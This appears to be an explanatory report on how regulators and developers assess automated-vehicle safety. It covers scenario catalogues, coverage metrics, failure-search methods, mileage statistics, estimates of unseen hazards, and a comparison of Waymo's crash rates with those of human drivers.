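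Newer models may reduce the dependence on fixed thresholds. *Benchmarking Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) proposes a reference driver model learned from large amounts of human driving in the intended ODD. The model covers safety, ride quality and interactions between several road users. It could probably reproduce how people usually respond to a cyclist or a merging truck, but it is likely to be least reliable in situations that rarely or never appear in its data, such as a street collapsing.

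### Judging the behaviour itself

An authority can instead describe careful driving and check whether the system drives that way. UN guidance drafted in 2026 permits this. A British proposal of 31 May, summarised under UNECE's *ADS guidance and interpretation document* (2026), asked manufacturers to explain how they apply the human standard, allowing for national differences. It named two kinds of approach, one based on reference drivers and the other on behaviour. UNECE's revised text treats the competent and careful driver as a general concept, presumes neither kind to be better and lets manufacturers combine them. It also calls for care in selecting and interpreting data on human drivers.

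Reddy, Nassif and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a Universal Evaluation Model for Careful and Competent Autonomous Driving*, argue that virtual testing focuses too much on avoiding collisions. Their framework links the skills a driver needs to criteria for judging them, both in single scenarios and across all of a system's driving. For the police officer, an assessor could require that after a signal to stop, the taxi stays put until somebody releases it or the officer has clearly left. A taxi that moved off early would fail even if no other vehicle was coming.

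Like test plans, specific criteria cover only what somebody thought to include. A broader criterion, such as "slow down when the scene makes no sense", covers far more unseen situations but is much harder to score. Two assessors could watch the same taxi pass the waving resident at 25 km/h and disagree about whether it had slowed enough.

Consumer Reports raised this problem in February, before the British proposal. It accepted the comparison with a hypothetical human as a general concept but called it "insufficient without objective evaluation criteria" that manufacturers and NHTSA could both apply. The guidance doesn't resolve this objection, because it lets the manufacturer choose the method. In a type-approval system the assessor can at least question that choice, so the lack of criteria is most serious under self-certification.

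Measurable criteria don't guarantee a good standard, though. The parameters of UN model 1 are specified to a hundredth of a second, but the model still crashed in three situations where real drivers avoided crashing. As a reasonable compromise, the applicant could choose its methods and pass marks before running the tests, and explain any case in which two methods disagree.

### What a good average can hide

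Suppose the example applicant predicts the following numbers of serious injuries for a year's driving, compared with human drivers covering the same miles:

| People seriously injured | Human drivers | Taxis |
|---|---|---|
| Vehicle occupants | 70 | 30 |
| Pedestrians and cyclists by day | 20 | 12 |
| Pedestrians and cyclists at night | 10 | 18 |
| Total | 100 | 60 |

The taxis injure 40% fewer people in total but 80% more pedestrians and cyclists at night. They would meet the target of fewer casualties overall, and arguably the EU's definition too, since it refers to the overall level of risk. Other parts of the EU rules could still stop them, such as the requirement that a system not put the protection of people inside the vehicle ahead of the protection of people outside it.

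The French transport ministry recommends checking both the overall risk and the risk in particular cases. *Safety demonstration of automated road transport systems* (2022), a method paper from the ministry's transport directorate, DGITM, adds separate analyses of particular scenarios, night driving, and groups such as people with reduced mobility. Some scenarios deserve attention however rarely they occur, because their consequences are severe or because they represent a whole family of situations.

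Waymo's collision tests apply a similar principle. The system must do at least as well as NIEON in each group of related scenarios, on both collisions and serious injuries. It must meet this standard separately for vehicles and for vulnerable road users, and the tests use a faster reference driver for vulnerable road users. However, pedestrians and cyclists share a group, so good results with cyclists could hide poor results with wheelchair users. Narrower groups would reveal this, but each would contain fewer tests, so chance would affect the results more.

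Casualty figures don't show some weaknesses. California barred Waymo's cars from freeways because they had driven into closed freeway lanes. By Waymo's account those drives hurt nobody, so they would have added nothing to any row of the table. An applicant whose only target is a casualty rate would have no reason to count such events as failures until somebody was hurt.

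## Building the scenario catalogue and measuring its gaps

Scenario tests can count a bad decision as a failure even if nobody gets hurt. EU rules require the manufacturer to document that its system is free of unreasonable risk in what the European Commission calls "the relevant scenarios". Somebody has to decide which scenarios are relevant, so in practice the applicant builds a catalogue and the assessor has to work out what is missing from it.

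### One scenario from collection to score

Suppose a taxi passes a bus at its stop, and a pedestrian hidden by the bus walks into the taxi's path. This scenario could enter the catalogue from data (crash records or everyday driving) or from expert knowledge, the two sources that Op den Camp and de Gelder (2025) distinguish in *Operationalization of Scenario-Based Safety Assessment of Automated Driving Systems*. The example applicant's driving logs contain 400,000 passes of a stopped bus, and in 40 of them a pedestrian stepped out dangerously close to the taxi. Crash records add cases that ended in a crash. Experts can add variants found in neither source, such as a passenger who crosses and then turns back for a forgotten bag.

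Engineers then describe the scene in layers, which makes it harder to leave something out. *6-Layer Model for a Structured Description and Categorization of Urban Traffic* (Scholtes, Westhofen and colleagues, 2020) extends a German research project's motorway model to cities.

| Layer | Content in the bus scenario |
|---|---|
| 1. Road network and traffic guidance | Two lanes, lane markings, bus stop sign |
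| 2. Roadside structures | Bus shelter, trees, street lamps |
| 3. Temporary modifications | None, or road works that narrow the lane |
| 4. Dynamic objects | Taxi, pedestrian and bus (even while it stands still) |
| 5. Environmental conditions | Rain, wet road, dusk |
| 6. Digital information | Map data, mobile coverage, current state of any traffic light |

The model covers only what an observer could physically see or measure, and leaves out goals and expected behaviour. In the street undermined by a leaking water main, the layers could record that a resident is waving both arms, but not that the waving is a warning.

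The same scenario can also be described at three levels of detail. Menzel, Bagschik and Maurer (2018) proposed these levels in *Scenarios for Development, Test and Validation of Automated Vehicles* because experts discuss hazards in words, while a simulator needs an exact value for every quantity.

| Level | The bus scenario |
|---|---|
| Functional (words) | A taxi passes a stopped bus; a pedestrian walks round the front of the bus into the taxi's path |
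| Logical (ranges) | Taxi speed 20–50 km/h; taxi 3–40 m away when the pedestrian appears; walking speed 1–4 m/s; gap between bus and taxi 1–2 m; road dry or wet |
| Concrete (values) | 40 km/h; 15 m; 1.5 m/s; 1.5 m; wet |

To choose test values, testers often try the two ends of each range, because software tends to fail at extremes. Here that would miss the collision that happens if the pedestrian appears when the taxi is 15 m away. At 3 m, the 5 m long taxi has gone by before the pedestrian reaches its path, and at 40 m it stops with 22 m to spare. An evenly spaced grid of values would catch this case if the steps were small enough, but *Clustering-based Criticality Analysis for Testing of Automated Driving Systems* (2023) notes that grids take a lot of computing and that a grid in an earlier experiment missed scenarios more critical than those it contained.

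Next, engineers turn the concrete scenario into a simulation or a physical test that they can run. *Finding Critical Scenarios for Automated Driving Systems* (2021), a literature review, calls this an executable scenario. The applicant might simulate 50,000 variants and repeat 30 of them on a track with a moving dummy, partly to check the simulation (a later section covers its realism).

Scoring takes judgement. With a half-second reaction and braking at 5 m/s² on the wet road, the taxi needs about 18 m to stop from 40 km/h. It has 15 m, so it hits the pedestrian at about 19 km/h. It would have stopped in 11 m from 30 km/h. A reference driver who starts at 40 km/h can't stop in time either, so the applicant should also score whether the taxi slowed beside the bus before the pedestrian appeared.

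Op den Camp and de Gelder point out that legal requirements differ in how far a test can show compliance. A test of minimum following distance gives a clear pass or fail. A duty to avoid foreseeable and preventable collisions requires an argument about which collisions qualify. For softer requirements, such as holding a steady course to avoid confusing other road users, the manufacturer can only show how the system responds and let the authority check samples.

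### What coverage figures leave out

Menzel and colleagues warned that the usual ways of choosing values lacked a meaningful measure of coverage. Researchers have since proposed many measures, and an applicant can reach 100% on several of them while leaving large gaps.

*Parameter coverage* is the share of a parameter's range that the tests have sampled. Engineers divide the range into bins, for example 5 m steps of distance, and count the bins that contain a test. If a taxi travelling at 30 km/h passes its test with a pedestrian 14 m away, the bin from 10 to 15 m counts as covered, even though the same taxi would hit the pedestrian at 10.5 m. Weissensteiner and Stettinger (2024), in *Explainable Safety Argumentation for the Deployment of Automated Vehicles*, propose acceptance criteria that account for both coverage and the uncertainty that the bins introduce. Both measures omit anything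 that was not made a parameter, such as an umbrella that changes the pedestrian's outline.

*Combinations* are a bigger problem. Twelve factors might describe the bus scenario: the four quantities in the table, the pedestrian's height and clothing, rain, light, grip, gradient, oncoming traffic and the distance to the vehicle behind. If each has ten values, there are 10^12 cases, a hundred times as many as in the earlier cut-in example. At one case per second each, 10,000 computers would need more than three years to run them all. Developers could instead run only as many scenarios as would correspond to the distance required in road tests, but Amersbach and Winner (2019), in *Defining Required and Feasible Test Coverage for Scenario-Based Validation*, estimated that even this number was about ten times what developers could simulate.

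Pairwise testing needs far fewer tests because it requires only that every value of each factor appear at least once with every value of each other factor. Twelve factors form 66 pairs, and each pair has 100 combinations of values, which makes 6,600 combinations to cover. Each test covers 66 of them, one for each pair of factors. At least 100 tests are needed, because a test can cover only one of a pair's 100 combinations. A standard mathematical construction covers all 6,600 in 121 tests.

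Pairwise testing needs far fewer tests than trying every combination, and it works well if failures depend on one or two factors. But any three factors have 1,000 combinations of values, and 121 tests can include at most about 12% of them. If the taxi fails only with one particular combination of rain, clothing and distance, the pairwise set will probably miss it. The set might also have missed the Waymo crash at the junction with the police officer, which depended on a combination of three elements.

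Developers mostly measure coverage for single factors or for combinations of two or three, according to Mühlenstädt and Bause (2026). In *A Graph-based Framework for Coverage Analysis in Autonomous Driving*, they propose describing a scene as a network of road users, linked by relations such as "following" or "oncoming", and checking how much of the recorded traffic matches a set of standard patterns. This method copes better when the number of vehicles varies between scenes, but someone still has to draw up the patterns.

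*Coverage of the ODD* asks whether the catalogue includes all the listed conditions. de Gelder, Buermann and Op den Camp (2024), in *Coverage Metrics for a Scenario Database for the Scenario-Based Assessment*, attach tags to scenarios and count how often each tag occurs in each scenario category. For a required count n, the measure is

coverage(n) = Σ min(n, number of scenarios with this tag in this category) / (n × tags × categories),

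where the sum runs over every pairing of a tag with a category. A pairing with fewer than n scenarios lowers the score, while extra scenarios elsewhere can't make up for it.

De Gelder and colleagues tried the measure on more than 200,000 scenarios from German motorways, using 18 tags and 10 categories. Every pairing occurred at least ten times, so coverage was 100% for n = 10. The recordings came from six locations and contained only cars and trucks, so an applicant could report the same 100% with no pedestrians in its data. Tags taken from the taxis' ODD would expose that gap. Those tags still wouldn't cover conditions the taxis meet outside the ODD, which the researchers leave for future work.

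*Completeness of scenario types* measures whether the list of categories is long enough. In the same experiment, the ten categories accounted for about 75% of the recorded moments. Adding an eleventh, "no vehicle ahead", raised this to 100%. De Gelder and colleagues acknowledge that broad categories make full coverage easy to reach. For example, "driving on a motorway" and "driving elsewhere" would together cover every moment of any drive. An assessor should therefore check how specific the categories are before looking at the percentage.

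The recordings can also be incomplete. If the applicant's sensors fail to detect people beside buses, those people never enter the logs, and the catalogue will lack the scenario that the taxis handle worst. Crash records and human observers can help fill some of these gaps because they don't depend on the taxis' sensors.

A checklist from outside the company can also help. *SCOUT* (Yildiz, Thornton and colleagues, 2025) uses 95 types of conflict from a large American study of human driving. People label a small set of recordings, a vision-language model labels many more, and a smaller model learns to assign the labels with little computation from data that the car has already processed. The applicant could use this tool to find conflict types that are rare or absent in its 20 million miles. But the small model can learn the larger one's labelling mistakes, and a list based on human drivers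 probably has no entry for a fleet that freezes at dark traffic lights.

### Estimating whether any types are missing

A classic puzzle asks how many packets a collector must buy to get every picture in a series. Suppose traffic contains 1,000 types of scenario, all equally likely, and each recorded scenario is an independent random draw. Once the collector has k types, the chance that the next draw brings a new one is (1,000 − k)/1,000, so the average wait is 1,000/(1,000 − k) draws. Adding up all the waits gives

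1,000 × (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/1,000) ≈ 7,485 draws.

The first 500 types take only about 690 draws, while the last one alone takes 1,000 on average. A complete catalogue takes about 7,500 draws, which sounds manageable.

The result depends on the types being equally likely. If one type turns up only once in a million draws, the average wait for that type alone is a million draws. After 7,500 draws the collector will probably have nearly all the others, but there is a 99% chance that the rare one is still missing.

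In *Did We Test All Scenarios for Automated and Autonomous Driving Systems?*, Hauer, Schmidt and colleagues (2019) propose a rule for deciding when to stop collecting driving scenarios. They count how often each known scenario type occurs, add a hypothetical undiscovered type with a chosen probability, and simulate drawing scenarios many times. They use the simulations to estimate how many scenarios must be drawn to see every type, including the hypothetical one, with 95% or 99% probability.

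For an imaginary type with a probability of 1 in 10,000, they needed about 30,000 draws at the 95% level in three of their four example distributions. The fourth needed about 48,000 because it already contained several types that were almost as rare. At 1 in 100,000, all four needed 300,000 or somewhat more. The number of known types hardly mattered. When one type is much rarer than the rest, the number of draws needed is close to 3 divided by its probability, because the chance of missing it in that many draws is e^(−3), or about 5%.

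In one example, Hauer and colleagues conclude from 50,000 recorded scenarios that, with 99% probability, no undiscovered type as common as 1 in 10,000 exists. Strictly, the calculation shows that if such a type existed, the recordings would have had a 99% chance of including it. It also allows for only one undiscovered type, but there may be thousands of rarer ones. The next section estimates how often a fleet would encounter any of these rarer types.

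The draws must also be independent and come from the places where the system will drive. Forty passes of the same bus stop in one afternoon are much less informative than forty passes of different stops over a year. Hauer and colleagues warn that collecting more data in flat country is unlikely to reveal the scenarios common in mountains. The level of detail matters too, as it does for the ODD. A catalogue with one entry for "pedestrian hidden by a vehicle" fills up sooner than one that separates buses, vans and rubbish trucks.

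### Methods that search for failures

Developers can use a computer to search for dangerous cases instead of waiting for them to occur. In the simplest kind of search, an optimiser runs a scenario, measures how close the taxi came to a collision, changes some of the scenario's values and keeps the changes that brought the taxi closer to one. For example, if a pedestrian appears 20 m ahead of a taxi travelling at 30 km/h, the optimiser would shorten that distance until the taxi could no longer stop in time.

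*SafePlanner* (Kim, Han et al., 2026) searched for failures in the planning software of Baidu Apollo, an open-source driving system. The researchers studied its code to find the transitions it can make between driving tasks, such as from following a lane to turning at traffic lights. They combined these transitions with movements of other vehicles and varied the most promising cases. A run counted as a failure if the car crashed, got stuck or didn't complete its trip. The 20,635 tests produced 520 hazardous behaviours, which the researchers traced to 15 root causes. They repaired four of these, and the corresponding failures disappeared. However, the tests exercised only 63% of the decision outcomes in the planning code.

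In *adaptive stress testing*, an algorithm searches for failures by choosing a disturbance at each time step, such as a pedestrian speeding up or a sensor reading becoming noisier. The algorithm is rewarded for causing a failure and penalized for choosing improbable disturbances, so it learns to find more likely failures. Without that penalty, it could have the pedestrian sprint straight at the taxi, causing a crash from which developers would learn very little.

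Both methods find failures without showing how common they are. *Importance sampling* also estimates their frequency. Testers make dangerous events more common in the simulation, then give each resulting crash less weight to compensate. A crash in case x gets the weight P(x)/q(x), where P(x) is the probability of x in real traffic and q(x) is its probability in the test.

In the applicant's logs, a pedestrian steps out dangerously close in 40 of 400,000 passes, or 1 in 10,000. Suppose engineers simulate 1,000 passes, use dangerous timing in half of them, and see 50 collisions. Each collision counts as 0.0001/0.5 = 0.0002, the logged frequency of dangerous timing divided by its simulated frequency. The estimated rate is therefore 50 × 0.0002/1,000, or one collision in 100,000 passes. With realistic timing, it would take about five million simulated passes to see 50 collisions. The estimate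 depends on the 1 in 10,000 figure, which is uncertain by roughly 30% either way because it comes from only 40 logged events. The estimate also omits any dangerous case that the engineers never simulate.

*Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles* (Feng, Sun and colleagues, 2023) combined importance sampling with machine learning. In the simulated traffic, the surrounding cars normally drive as people do in recorded data, but at selected moments a neural network makes one of them perform a hostile manoeuvre, such as cutting in sharply. Training such a network is hard because almost every moment of driving is uneventful and provides no information about crashes. The researchers therefore removed the uneventful moments and joined up the critical ones. In a preliminary experiment, this discarded more than 99% of the time steps, and the network learned to cause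 crashes, which ordinary reinforcement learning failed to do.

Overall, the method was between a thousand and a hundred thousand times faster. On a simulated two-lane motorway, estimating the crash rate to a set precision took about 91,000 short test drives instead of 190 million. The researchers also drove a real car on two test tracks while feeding it virtual traffic. They needed 156 tests on one track and 117 on the other, compared with more than 20 million on each if the virtual cars had behaved normally.

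The speed-up applies to only part of the problem, because Feng and colleagues mainly varied two of the six layers, road geometry and moving objects, and the moving objects were all other vehicles. Extending the method to weather, road works and pedestrians behind buses would need more data and development. On average, the method gives the same answer as ordinary testing in the same simulated traffic, so any errors in that traffic affect its results too.

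These search methods only rearrange elements already in the simulation. Language models may help add new ones. In *A Local Agentic AI Framework to Generate Edge Case Scenarios*, Hodge, Paterson and Alexander (2026) have one model write test scenarios from a system's requirements and a description of its surroundings. A second model criticises each scenario, the first revises it, and a simulator runs it. Depending on the result, the program tries variations or starts over. They report that the program found more hazards than the methods they compared it with, and it runs on a laptop. They tested it on robot navigation, so its value for city driving is less certain.

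Hüger (2026), in *Do Not Forget the Obvious RISC*, used a language model to suggest conditions in which a camera system might overlook pedestrians, such as when vehicles partly hide them. After reviewing the list, he used it to pick 200 of 1,000 street images for testing. The detector missed a pedestrian under one of the listed conditions in 98.5% of these images, compared with 34% of a random selection. These figures show how well the selection concentrates failures, not how often failures happen on the road. The model had also suggested night and glare, but the 1,000 images included only two night scenes and three with glare, so testing those conditions properly would require collecting more images.

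### When a search finds nothing

A failure found in a search proves that the system can fail in that scenario, provided the simulation is realistic enough. A search that finds no failures shows only that one method, with a given amount of computing and a given set of parameters, didn't find any. Weissensteiner and Stettinger conclude that searches for counterexamples are useful in development but can't support general statements about how a system performs across its ODD.

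Random testing is less efficient than an optimiser at finding failures but allows a firmer conclusion when it finds none. If the applicant draws 10,000 bus scenarios independently from a realistic distribution and the taxi passes them all, the assessor can say with 95% confidence that it fails in fewer than 3 in 10,000 scenarios from that distribution. Ten thousand steps of an optimiser give no such limit, because each step depends on the previous ones and they may all fall in one small region of the parameter space. A sensible applicant would use an optimiser to search for failures and random testing to limit how frequent they could be.

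The assessor can also check how well the search finds faults. Engineers could plant 20 known faults in a copy of the software and run the same search on it. A clean result on the real software is weak evidence if the search finds only 8 of them and stronger evidence if it finds 19, although planted faults are likely to resemble the kinds engineers already know about. After a repair, the applicant should replay the old failures and run a new search from different starting points.

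### The case for and against shared databases

Several scenario databases exist, including Safety Pool, StreetWise and ADScene. Op den Camp and de Gelder argue for connecting them. Each organisation usually stores scenarios in its own format and collects them in a limited area, so no single database is likely to cover a whole ODD, especially its rare events. European research projects are building a common layer through which a user can search many databases at once. Authorities could also use this service, because the UN's assessment method requires scenarios but doesn't supply the tools for choosing them. An assessor could look for scenarios that the applicant had left out, and assess several applicants on the same ones. Companies new to a city could learn from incidents that other companies had there.

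One objection is that a good test for one system can be worthless for another. Pretschner, Hauer and Schmidt argue that reusing recorded drives as test cases is generally equivalent to testing at random, and that each new system needs new cases. In the bus scenario, for example, the taxi is travelling at 40 km/h and hits a pedestrian who appears 15 m ahead. A later software version that slows to 30 km/h beside buses would pass that test easily but still hit someone who appeared at 10 m, a weakness the recorded case would not reveal.

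Publishing the tests also encourages manufacturers to tune their systems to them. Weissensteiner and Stettinger argue that with any fixed test list, developers optimise for the chosen tests and the results stop reflecting performance in the rest of the ODD. A large public database would be harder to tune to than a short list, but it might also give applicants an excuse to stop looking once they had passed everything in it. Companies that have spent heavily on collecting rare scenarios may also be reluctant to share them with competitors.

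Most of these objections concern concrete scenarios. A public database could hold the descriptions in words, the parameter ranges and the frequencies observed in traffic, but not the exact values, which would be worked out for each system. Everyone would know that a pedestrian may step out from behind a bus, but the applicant would have to search for the distances at which its own taxis fail, and the authority could choose some values itself and keep them secret until the day of the test.

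## Estimating the risk from situations not yet met

A scenario catalogue contains only situations that somebody has recorded or imagined. Driving on public roads also exposes the example applicant's taxis to situations that nobody would have listed. If the taxis do little harm over enough miles, the assessor can estimate an upper limit on the total risk without knowing what the unseen situations are. Because serious harm is rare, this requires a very large number of miles.

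### What miles without a death can rule out

The applicant reports no fatal crash in its 20 million test miles. If fatal crashes happen independently and at a constant rate of λ per mile, the chance of having none in n miles is e^(−λn). That chance drops to 5% when

λn = ln 20 ≈ 3, or λ ≈ 3/n.

If a system drives 20 million miles without a fatal crash, the assessor can reject any rate above 15 fatal crashes per 100 million miles with 95% confidence. At a higher rate, the chance of at least one fatal crash over that distance would have been more than 95%.

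American drivers are far below that limit. Their rate in 2025 was 1.10 deaths per 100 million miles, according to NHTSA's *Trump’s Transportation Department Announces Record-Low Traffic Deaths & Fatality Rates in 2025*. For the first quarter of 2026, NHTSA's *Traffic Safety Facts Crash Stats* (2026) puts it at 0.99. Taxis ten times as deadly as human drivers would still have had about an 11% chance of finishing the test programme without a fatal crash. (Deaths slightly outnumber fatal crashes, because some crashes kill several people, but that hardly matters here.)

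In 2016 two researchers at the RAND Corporation, Kalra and Paddock, in *Driving to Safety*, used this reasoning to work out how far a system must drive to match human drivers, who at the time caused 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. The answer was 275 million miles without a single death. They also calculated the miles for two harder tasks, and for more frequent events:

| Task, at 95% confidence | Deaths | Reported injuries | Reported crashes |
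|---|---|---|---|
| Show a rate no higher than the human one, if no such event occurs | 275 million | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
| Measure a rate equal to the human one to within 20% | 8.8 billion | 125 million | 51 million |
| Show a rate below the human one, if it is really 20% lower (80% chance of success) | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

The figure in the second row depends on how many deaths a tester has to observe. Estimating the death rate to within 20% takes (1.96/0.2)² ≈ 96 deaths, which at the human rate would occur over 8.8 billion miles. At 50 million miles a year, the applicant's fleet would need five and a half years to drive the 275 million miles and more than 200 years to drive the 11 billion.

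Crashes and injuries are common enough to measure, but an assessor who relies on them has to assume that deaths fall along with them. That assumption may hold in ordinary traffic, but it is less certain for unseen situations, because a system might drive thousands of miles without even minor damage and then do something very dangerous when it meets one.

The count of zero may also understate the taxis' risk. If safety drivers sat behind the wheel during the tests, they will have prevented some crashes, so the applicant has to reconstruct what the taxi would have done if the driver had not taken over each time. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) adds that test miles support a reliability claim only for the software version that drove them.

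The assumption of independence is also doubtful, because one cause can affect many vehicles in a fleet at once, as the San Francisco power cut did. Betschinske and colleagues list independence and a constant rate among the assumptions behind the usual mileage targets.

Standard-setters haven't solved the problem these numbers pose. Betschinske and colleagues quote a draft of the technical specification ISO/TS 5083, which suggests that Level 3 systems need about as much road testing as current Level 2 systems. Manufacturers could afford that much testing, but it would leave the death rate almost unmeasured.

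### Adding evidence from before the road tests

The 3/n limit does not account for what the applicant knew about its system before testing. Bayesian inference can use that knowledge, but it normally requires a complete prior distribution, which assigns a probability to every possible death rate, and nobody can justify one in that much detail.

*Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao, Salako and colleagues, 2020) uses conservative Bayesian inference, which requires much less from the assessor. The assessor gives a probability θ that the system already meets an ambitious engineering goal of ε deaths per mile, and a lower limit on the death rate any real vehicle could achieve. Many prior distributions fit those two statements, and the method uses the one least favourable to the applicant.

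Suppose the applicant wants to show that its rate is no higher than p. If nobody has died in n miles, the least favourable prior puts probability θ on a rate of exactly ε and the rest on a rate only just above p. A system that misses the requirement so narrowly is the hardest kind of bad system for test miles to expose. Bayes' theorem then gives

confidence = θ / (θ + (1 − θ)e^(−(p − ε)n)).

Zhao and colleagues set p at the human rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles and ε a hundred times lower. With θ = 90%, the system must drive 69 million miles without a death to reach 95% confidence, a quarter of Kalra and Paddock's figure. With θ = 10%, it must drive 476 million, well above their figure.

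For the applicant's 20 million miles, the formula raises a prior confidence of 90% to about 92%, and one of 10% to about 12%. The result depends almost entirely on the prior, so the assessor should spend most of the time questioning where the prior came from.

With θ = 90%, a single death raises the distance required for the same claim from 69 million miles to about 1.6 billion. The least favourable prior now puts its 90% on an almost perfect system, with a death rate at the floor Zhao and colleagues assume, one in 10^15 miles. Such a system would almost never kill anyone, so a death is strong evidence that the real system is less safe than that. The floor is debatable, but raising it a thousandfold still leaves more than 900 million miles to drive.

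Zhao and colleagues suggest that an applicant could justify 90% by backing up the learned software with a simple safety subsystem, for example one that stops the car. Engineers can verify such a subsystem by conventional methods. The assessor would also need to know how often similar systems, verified in similar ways, turned out to be as safe as their makers believed.

BMW used a related method for a Level 3 system that drives in motorway traffic jams. In *Safety Integrity Framework for Automated Driving*, Werling, Faller and colleagues (2025) use the term "approval trap" for building a system first and then trying to prove its safety by driving it. They prefer to measure the parts and calculate the risk of the whole system.

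In a simplified example from Werling and colleagues, a car brakes if at least two of its three sensors detect a pedestrian. In 1,000 encounters, the sensors miss the pedestrian 0, 1 and 2 times respectively. Allowing for the small sample, their estimated failure probabilities are about 1, 2 and 3 in 1,000. If the sensors fail independently, two or more fail together in about 11 of every million encounters. Supporting the same estimate by testing the car as a whole would take about 100,000 encounters without a failure, so knowing the design cuts the data needed by a factor of about 100.

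The saving depends on the camera, laser and radar failing independently, which Werling and colleagues assume because the three sensors work on different principles. An unseen situation could cause two of them to fail for the same reason. If that happened in 1 encounter in 10,000, the real failure rate would be about ten times the calculated one, and a sample of 1,000 encounters would have a 90% chance of containing no such case.

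### The chance that the next event is new

The assessor still doesn't know how much of the taxis' driving will involve unseen situations. A method developed by Alan Turing and I. J. Good can estimate this. The chance that the next event is of a new type is roughly the number of types seen exactly once divided by the total number of events observed.

Suppose the applicant's engineers find 5,000 unusual events in the latest 13.7 million test miles and sort them into types. If 60 types occurred only once, the estimated probability that the next unusual event will be of a new type is 60/5,000, or 1.2%.

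Setting aside one event at a time and checking whether the other 4,999 include its type shows why this works. Its type is missing from the others if the event was the only one of its type, which is true of 60 of the 5,000 events. Simple frequencies would put the chance of a new type at zero because, as *How Much is Unseen Depends Chiefly on Information About the Seen* (2024) explains, they distribute all the probability over types already observed.

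If unusual events stay as common as they were in testing, the fleet of 1,000 taxis will meet about 50 a day. If 1.2% of them are of types that the approval evidence lacked, the fleet will meet about four such events a week, or roughly 220 a year.

The estimate of 220 encounters a year is a third of the 670 obtained by assuming a thousand rare kinds of situation. If there really were a thousand, each occurring once in 50 million miles, about 200 of them should have appeared exactly once in the 13.7 million miles, but only 60 did. At 220 encounters a year, meeting the EU's indicative target would require that no more than about one in 800 be fatal.

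The assessor can restrict the estimate to hazardous types by using a version from *Optimal discovery with probabilistic expert advice* (2011) that counts only "interesting" items. If 9 of the 60 types seen only once were hazardous, the estimated chance that the next situation is of a new hazardous type is 9/5,000, and the fleet would meet one about every 11 days.

A single example of a type is also weak evidence that a system can handle it. *Blind-Spot Mass* (2026) extends the method to situations with fewer examples than a chosen minimum. If 25 of the applicant's types occurred twice, the chance that the next event belongs to a type with exactly one earlier example is about 2 × 25/5,000, or 1%. New types and types with one earlier example would together make up 2.2% of unusual events, or slightly more than one a day.

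Like the earlier estimates of missing scenario types, all these figures assume independent draws from one fixed source, a condition that *NOVA* (2026), a paper on discovery by AI systems, states. Test miles from a dry summer, for example, can't be used to predict the situations a system will meet in winter.

The general error bounds in *NOVA* shrink with the square root of the sample size. For 5,000 events they are roughly 1.4 percentage points, which is more than the estimate itself. The error is probably much smaller in practice, because chance would change the count of 60 by about 8 either way, putting the estimate between roughly 1.0% and 1.4%.

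How the events are sorted into types probably matters more than this statistical error. Coarser types make the evidence look more complete, as they do in the scenario catalogue, so the assessor could ask people outside the company to sort the same events and then compare their counts with the company's. Neither count will include events that the taxi's sensors missed.

The method also has a limited reach. I. J. Good and George Toulmin extended it to larger future samples. If 14 types occurred three times and 9 occurred four times, their formula for the number of new types begins

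60t − 25t² + 14t³ − 9t⁴ + …,

where t is the number of future events as a multiple of the 5,000 already collected. For the next 50 days (t = 0.5), it predicts about 25 new types. That is fewer than 0.6 × 50 = 30, because some of the new types will occur more than once. For the next 300 days (t = 3), the first four terms add up to −396, which is meaningless. The formula becomes unstable once t exceeds 1, so the applicant's data support a forecast of about 100 days. This is one reason to let a fleet grow in stages.

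### When the rare hazards don't run out

Philip Koopman, an engineer at Carnegie Mellon University, has argued that the risk may not fall steadily even as developers repair many of the problems that the fleet discovers. Once they have fixed the common hazards, the remaining risk may come from an enormous number of rare ones (a "heavy tail"), and fixing any one of them barely changes the total.

In each of two imaginary cities, an automated taxi at first meets a hazard it can't handle once every 10,000 miles, and developers update it to handle each kind of hazard as soon as it appears.

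| | City A | City B |
|---|---|---|
| Kinds of hazard | 100 | 100,000 |
| Each kind occurs once in | 1 million miles | 1 billion miles |
| Kinds fixed after 20 million miles | 100 | 1,980 |
| Share of the original risk that remains | Almost none | 98% |

The developers in city B do twenty times as much repair work and achieve almost nothing, because most of the hazards they fix would not have occurred again for years.

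The applicant's records can help the assessor judge which city is the better comparison. If there were 60 one-off types after the first 2,500 unusual events and still 60 after 5,000, the chance of a new type has halved, from 2.4% to 1.2%. If there were 30 after the first 2,500 and 60 after 5,000, the chance has stayed at 1.2%.

Koopman's argument is strongest if every kind of hazard needs its own fix. But an automated taxi that slows down whenever it cannot interpret a scene could cope with thousands of kinds of hazard that its developers never saw. The disagreement is therefore largely about how well good behaviour carries over to new situations. Waymo's repeated trouble with closed freeway lanes supports the view that it carries over poorly, since a fix failed to work even for other closures. Waymo's crash statistics offer some support for the more optimistic view.

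### Waymo's crash record

By the end of June 2026, Waymo had driven 271.3 million miles with no human driver, in Phoenix, Los Angeles, Austin, Atlanta and the San Francisco Bay Area. It reports 82% fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have had over the same distance, at 0.67 per million miles compared with 3.77. Crashes with serious injuries or deaths were 95% less frequent, with about 3 where human drivers would have had 58.

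Waymo counts its own crashes, regardless of fault, from the reports it must file with NHTSA. For human drivers, it uses police records and mileage data from the counties where it operates, excluding freeways. It gives more weight to the parts of each city where its cars drive most. It also raises the human injury figure because an estimated 32% of injury crashes are never reported to police. Without that increase, the reduction would still be about 74%.

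Both sides of the comparison count crashed vehicles rather than crashes. Nationally, there are 1.9 police-reported crashes per million miles but 3.3 crashed vehicles, because most crashes involve more than one vehicle. Comparing a fleet's crashed-vehicle rate with the national crash rate would make the fleet look much worse than it is.

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, which American insurers fund, has checked Waymo's record by a different method. In *Rise of the machines*, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) read descriptions of 736 incidents involving several companies' vehicles and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported each one to the police. They counted 64 such crashes for Waymo's driverless cars in about 50 million miles between 2021 and 2024. That rate was 68% lower than the rate for human drivers in the same areas, and the rate of crashes with injuries was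 81% lower.

The two comparisons use very different benchmarks for human drivers in San Francisco. Waymo estimates 6.71 injury crashes per million miles, while Teoh and colleagues estimate 1.27. Waymo's adjustments probably explain much of the gap, along with differences in area and period. Waymo's cars had 90% fewer injury crashes than human drivers in one comparison and 76% fewer in the other, so the finding that they have far fewer looks solid, even though the exact percentage is uncertain.

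Part of the advantage arises because nearly half of the 64 cars had nobody inside, so fewer people could get hurt. But Waymo also reports 82% fewer crashes in which an airbag went off in any vehicle, a measure that depends much less on how many people were on board.

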